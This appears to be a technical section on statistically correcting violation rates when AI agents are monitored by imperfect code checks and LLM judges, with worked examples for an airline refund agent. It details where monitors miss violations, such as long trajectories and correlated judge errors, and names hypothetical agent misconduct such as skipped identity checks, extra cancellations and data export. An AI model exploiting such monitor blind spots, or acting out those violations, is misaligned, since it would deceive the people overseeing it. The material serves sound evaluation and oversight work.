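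Splitting a broad question into specific ones saves time and makes disagreements easier to resolve. "Was this disclosure appropriate?" combines several questions: what the agent disclosed, whether the recipient was entitled to it, whether the agent had a less intrusive option, and whether the benefit justified the harm. Code can often answer the first, and a written policy may answer the second. Reviewers then know whether they disagree about a value or a fact, and rechecking the log can settle only disagreements about facts. The failed checklists in the Remote Labor Index are a reason to keep one overall question at the end, since a run can pass every specific question and still be unacceptable. Reviewers should also be able to answer that the evidence is inconclusive. A test oracle is a partial function, so it doesn't have to return a verdict for every case, and forcing a verdict on motive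 from an ambiguous record would hide the lack of evidence.

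## Estimating the true rate of unsafe behaviour from imperfect oracles

Evaluators usually report a rate, such as the share of runs in which an agent broke a rule. If they used an imperfect oracle to label the runs, that rate includes the oracle's false alarms and leaves out the violations it missed. Evaluators can correct the rate if they know how often the oracle makes each kind of error.

### Correcting a reported rate

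Let p be the true share of unacceptable runs and q the share that the oracle flags. The oracle's sensitivity s is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity c is the share of acceptable runs it passes. A sound oracle has s = 1 and a complete one has c = 1. The flagged runs are the violations it catches plus the acceptable runs it wrongly rejects:

q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Rearranging gives q + c − 1 = (s + c − 1)p, and therefore

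p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges.

Suppose an oracle with sensitivity s = 0.60 and specificity c = 0.95 flags 17 percent of runs. The true rate of violations is then 0.12 / 0.55, or about 22 percent. In 1,000 runs, about 218 are violations, of which the oracle catches 131. It also flags 39 of the 782 acceptable runs, for a total of 170 flagged runs.

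If the same oracle flags 5 percent of runs, the corrected rate is zero, because it would flag that many even if the agent never did anything wrong. Its raw rate is too high when fewer than about 11 percent of runs are violations and too low when more are. If the oracle flags only 3 percent of runs, the formula gives −3.6 percent. Evaluators would report zero, but a clearly negative result suggests that they have underestimated the specificity.

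The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one. Suppose the oracle judged n runs, and people had labelled m₁ violations and m₀ acceptable runs to measure s and c. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

With 1,000 judged runs and 100 labelled runs of each kind, the 95 percent confidence interval in the example runs from 13 to 30 percent. Judging an unlimited number of runs would reduce the margin of error only from 8.3 to 7.2 percentage points, so adding human labels would help more. Most of the uncertainty from labelling comes from the specificity estimate, so acceptable runs are the better ones to label next.

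### Error rates measured on another agent

The correction assumes that s and c describe the runs under evaluation. Evaluators may be tempted to measure them once and reuse them for every agent, but a judge's errors can depend on the trajectory, and different agents produce different trajectories. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting error. If the oracle's real sensitivity and specificity on agent a are s_a and c_a, the corrected estimate differs from the true rate by

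[p(s_a − s) + (1 − p)(c − c_a)] / (s + c − 1)

Suppose the agent in the example produces longer runs, in which the judge catches only 40 percent of violations. The correction still assumes 60 percent, so it gives a rate of 14 percent instead of the true 22. A second agent with a true rate of 18 percent, for which the 60 percent figure is correct, will look worse than the first although it is safer.

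Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of the successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest third. The analysis concerns success, not safety, and does not show that length itself caused the drop. In a partly simulated test with four agents, a correction with shared error rates was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

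Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in real data where a corrected estimate reversed the true ranking of two small models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. The judge's s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49 points.

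On mathematics questions, the models were practically tied and the judge's quality did not differ clearly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting s + c − 1 for each model, but treats similar values as necessary, not sufficient, for a good estimate.

### Error rates for rare violations

If 1 percent of runs are violations, a random sample of 500 labelled runs contains about five. An oracle that catches three of them has an estimated sensitivity of 60 percent, but the confidence interval runs from 23 to 88 percent. Planting violations provides more cases, but measures sensitivity only to the kinds planted.

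Specificity is also a problem. Even if the oracle passes all 495 acceptable runs in the sample, its false-alarm rate could still be 0.6 percent. At a sensitivity of 60 percent, the violations it correctly flags also make up 0.6 percent of all runs, so up to half of its flags could be false.

Pinterest has the same problem with its daily estimate of the share of views that go to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling model mainly to avoid false alarms. It applies the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

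### A few human labels and many automated verdicts

Evaluators can have people label a random sample of the new agent's own runs instead of relying on error rates measured elsewhere. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this sample to correct the judge's average error. Suppose a judge flags 17 percent of 10,000 runs. In a random sample of 500 further runs, it flags 18 percent and people find violations in 23 percent. The judge's rate is 5 points too low in the sample, so the agent's estimated violation rate is 17 + 5 = 22 percent.

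A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

estimate = h + λ(q − q_h)

Here h is the share of sampled runs that people label as violations, q_h is the share of those same runs that the judge flags, and q is the share it flags in the other runs. The original method uses λ = 1, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance.

The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) show how much precision the judge adds. With s = 0.60, c = 0.95 and a true rate of 22 percent, the 500 labels and the judge together are as precise as about 770 labels alone. At a true rate of 1 percent, they are only as precise as about 530. At that lower rate, the original method would do worse than ignoring the judge, because false alarms would add so much noise that its estimate would be only as precise as one from about 90 labels.

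Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used human votes for a tenth of the comparisons and judges' verdicts for the rest. The 90 percent confidence intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with the Rogan–Gladen correction, so PPI++ was the better correction here. For some pairs of models, intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true rate. However, the ordinary formula would have given widths of about 0.23 to 0.26 from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so adding these weak judges' verdicts did not narrow the intervals.

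Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the Rogan–Gladen correction. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly, though one did on an easier benchmark. Judges help most when the true rate is near 50 percent, but most safety tests have much lower rates. Even near 50 percent, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be correct about 85 percent of the time to improve the estimate.

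A related question is whether an agent's failure rate is below a limit t. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use human labels to estimate s and c, then test whether the judge's flags are rare enough to certify the system. In large samples, this test detects a safe system more often than human labels alone only if

(s + c − 1)² > [t² s(1 − s)/p + (1 − t)² c(1 − c)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

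With a limit of 5 percent and a true rate of 2 percent, the judge in the example falls far short of the condition, because the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 3.8. A judge with s = 0.90 and c = 0.999 meets the condition, with 0.81 on the left and 0.62 on the right.

**The labelled runs have to be a random sample of the runs being evaluated.** If evaluators reuse labels from an older agent with a different rate of violations, prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid in that case, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. Both methods treat the human label as ground truth, so neither corrects for violations that people overlook.

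Some runs can have a higher chance of being sampled than others. An evaluator could label half of the flagged runs and a twentieth of the others, then count each labelled flagged run 2 times and each of the other labelled runs 20 times. Ameur and colleagues combine such weights with predictions of the human labels, and the estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In a simulation with 48 types of trajectory, labelling a random 12 percent of runs gave an average error of about 2 points. Correcting each type with its own error rates gave an error of 19 points with 600 labels and 8 points with 4,800.

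Evaluators also have to decide in advance when to stop sampling. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results. Ameur and colleagues simulated an evaluator who recalculates an ordinary 95 percent interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5 percent of simulations. Their wider interval, which allows for repeated checks, did so in 99.5 percent.

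### What zero observed violations show

If an agent commits violations at rate p, the probability of none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With a perfect oracle, zero violations in 300 runs give an upper bound of about 1 percent on the true violation rate p. If the oracle catches only a fraction s = 0.60 of violations, the 1 percent is a bound on the detected rate sp, so the bound on p is 1 percent / 0.60, or about 1.7 percent.

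The oracle's sensitivity is also an estimate. If the oracle caught 24 of 40 planted violations, its true sensitivity could be as low as 45 percent, which raises the bound to 2.2 percent. If the oracle never catches a certain kind of violation, zero flags put no bound on how often that kind occurs.

An oracle with a specificity of 0.95 would raise false alarms on about 15 of 300 good runs, and the probability that it raises none is about two in ten million. An evaluator who gets no flags from such an oracle should therefore check whether it ran properly. If it flags 15 runs and people find no violations in them, the bound of 1.7 percent still applies.

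The runs must also be independent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false positives among 20 independent components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9 percent. Counting 54 smaller units within the same data lowers the bound to 5.4 percent. The airline could make the same mistake by running 20 task templates 15 times each. If the agent behaves the same way on every run of a template, the 300 runs contain only 20 independent results, and the bound is 13.9 percent instead of 1 percent. *ZeroGate* (2026), which tests a system for controlling agents' actions, found no wrongly allowed actions in 1,360 cases, but warns that these related, purpose-written cases do not establish an error rate for real use.

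A report of "0%" may not mean zero violations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that readers also need the number of trials and the rounding rule, since 4 violations in 1,000 runs round to 0%. Its examples from developers' reports use different units, such as repeated attempts at one task or tasks with up to 30 attempts each.

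When violations are very rare, a clean test result hardly distinguishes a safe agent from a less safe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent on a test with 520 prompts. The probability of observing no harm is 59 percent at the higher rate and 77 percent at the lower, so a clean result only weakly favours the lower rate. The same test is useful for ruling out higher rates, because 520 clean results put the rate below about 0.6 percent.

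More runs help when estimating a failure rate, but the number needed is inversely proportional to the rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes failures more common and uses the amplified rate to estimate the original one. It also describes a related method by Pernice and Aranguri, who measure failures at several points between a model and a less safe variant, then fit a trend. Such estimates depend on the trend continuing in the range where nobody has observed a failure.

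Every bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. Li and colleagues ranked twelve models on each of four agent-safety benchmarks. The rankings agreed little, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). Perfect oracles would not remove this disagreement if the benchmarks measure different kinds of safety.

### Combining two oracles

An evaluator with two oracles can flag a run if either one flags it, or only if both do. The first rule misses fewer violations and raises more false alarms, and the second does the reverse. How much either rule changes depends on whether the oracles make their errors on the same runs. Suppose a code check and a judge each catch 60 of 100 violations:

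| Verdicts on 100 violations | Same 60 caught | Independent errors | Least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 60 | 36 | 20 |
| Only the code check flags | 0 | 24 | 40 |
| Only the judge flags | 0 | 24 | 40 |
| Neither flags | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Caught if either flag is enough | 60 | 84 | 100 |
| Caught if both must flag | 60 | 36 | 20 |

If the two oracles catch the same violations, the second detects no additional ones. The number of false alarms also depends on whether the oracles flag the same runs. If each oracle wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 acceptable runs, the either-flag rule raises between 50 and 100 false alarms, and the both-flag rule raises between 0 and 50. The separate error rates therefore do not determine the sensitivity and specificity of a combined rule, which have to be estimated from labelled runs.

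The overlap between the judge and the scripts also varies with the agent. In tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the scripts found an unsafe outcome in a run the judge rated safe on 13.79 percent of tasks with GPT-5 as the agent and 5.69 percent with GPT-4o. Adding the scripts to the judge therefore produced more than twice as many new flags for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o.

If three oracles make independent errors and each does better than chance, their pattern of agreement is in theory enough to calculate the sensitivity and specificity of each one without human labels. But language models' errors are often correlated. When Ameur and colleagues increased the correlation in a simulation, the average error of this method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. Human labels on a random 10 percent of runs kept the error between 0.6 and 1 point.

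### A staged design for the refund task

Suppose the airline records 10,000 independent runs of the refund task with different customers and amounts. It first applies the state check and the path rules to every run. These catch an unchanged database, an extra cancellation, a skipped identity check and an attempted export.

A judge then answers the questions that code cannot decide, such as whether a message misled the customer, and gives an overall verdict on the run. The airline doesn't show the judge the result of the code checks, because a single sentence about an earlier review can change a judge's verdict. For the same reason, the people who read runs in the last stage do not see either verdict. They read every run on which code and judge disagree, a random sample of the runs that both accept, and a few that both reject:

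| Code checks | Judge | Runs | Runs people read | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Reject | 400 | 50 at random, all violations | 400 |
| Reject | Accept | 200 | All | 150 |
| Accept | Reject | 300 | All | 120 |
| Accept | Accept | 9,100 | 500 at random, 5 violations | 91 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 1,050 | 761 |

The estimated rate is 7.6 percent. Without human review, the estimate would have been 6 percent using the code checks alone, 9 percent using the either-flag rule and 4 percent using the both-flag rule.

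Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the runs that both oracles accepted. People found five violations in a sample of 500 of these runs, which is consistent with a rate between 0.4 and 2.3 percent, or between 39 and 211 missed violations in all 9,100. If this were the only uncertainty, the overall rate would be between 7.1 and 8.8 percent. Even if people had found no violations in the sample, these 9,100 runs could still have contained about 55.

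The airline could reduce this uncertainty by reading more of the accepted runs, especially those the judge was least confident about, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It could also use the five missed violations to improve its checks. If the agent wrote out a card number in words each time, the airline could add a rule for that and test it on new planted cases. When it replaces the agent's model, it can keep the code checks and the judge's prompt, but people have to read a new sample because the new agent may make mistakes that both oracles miss.
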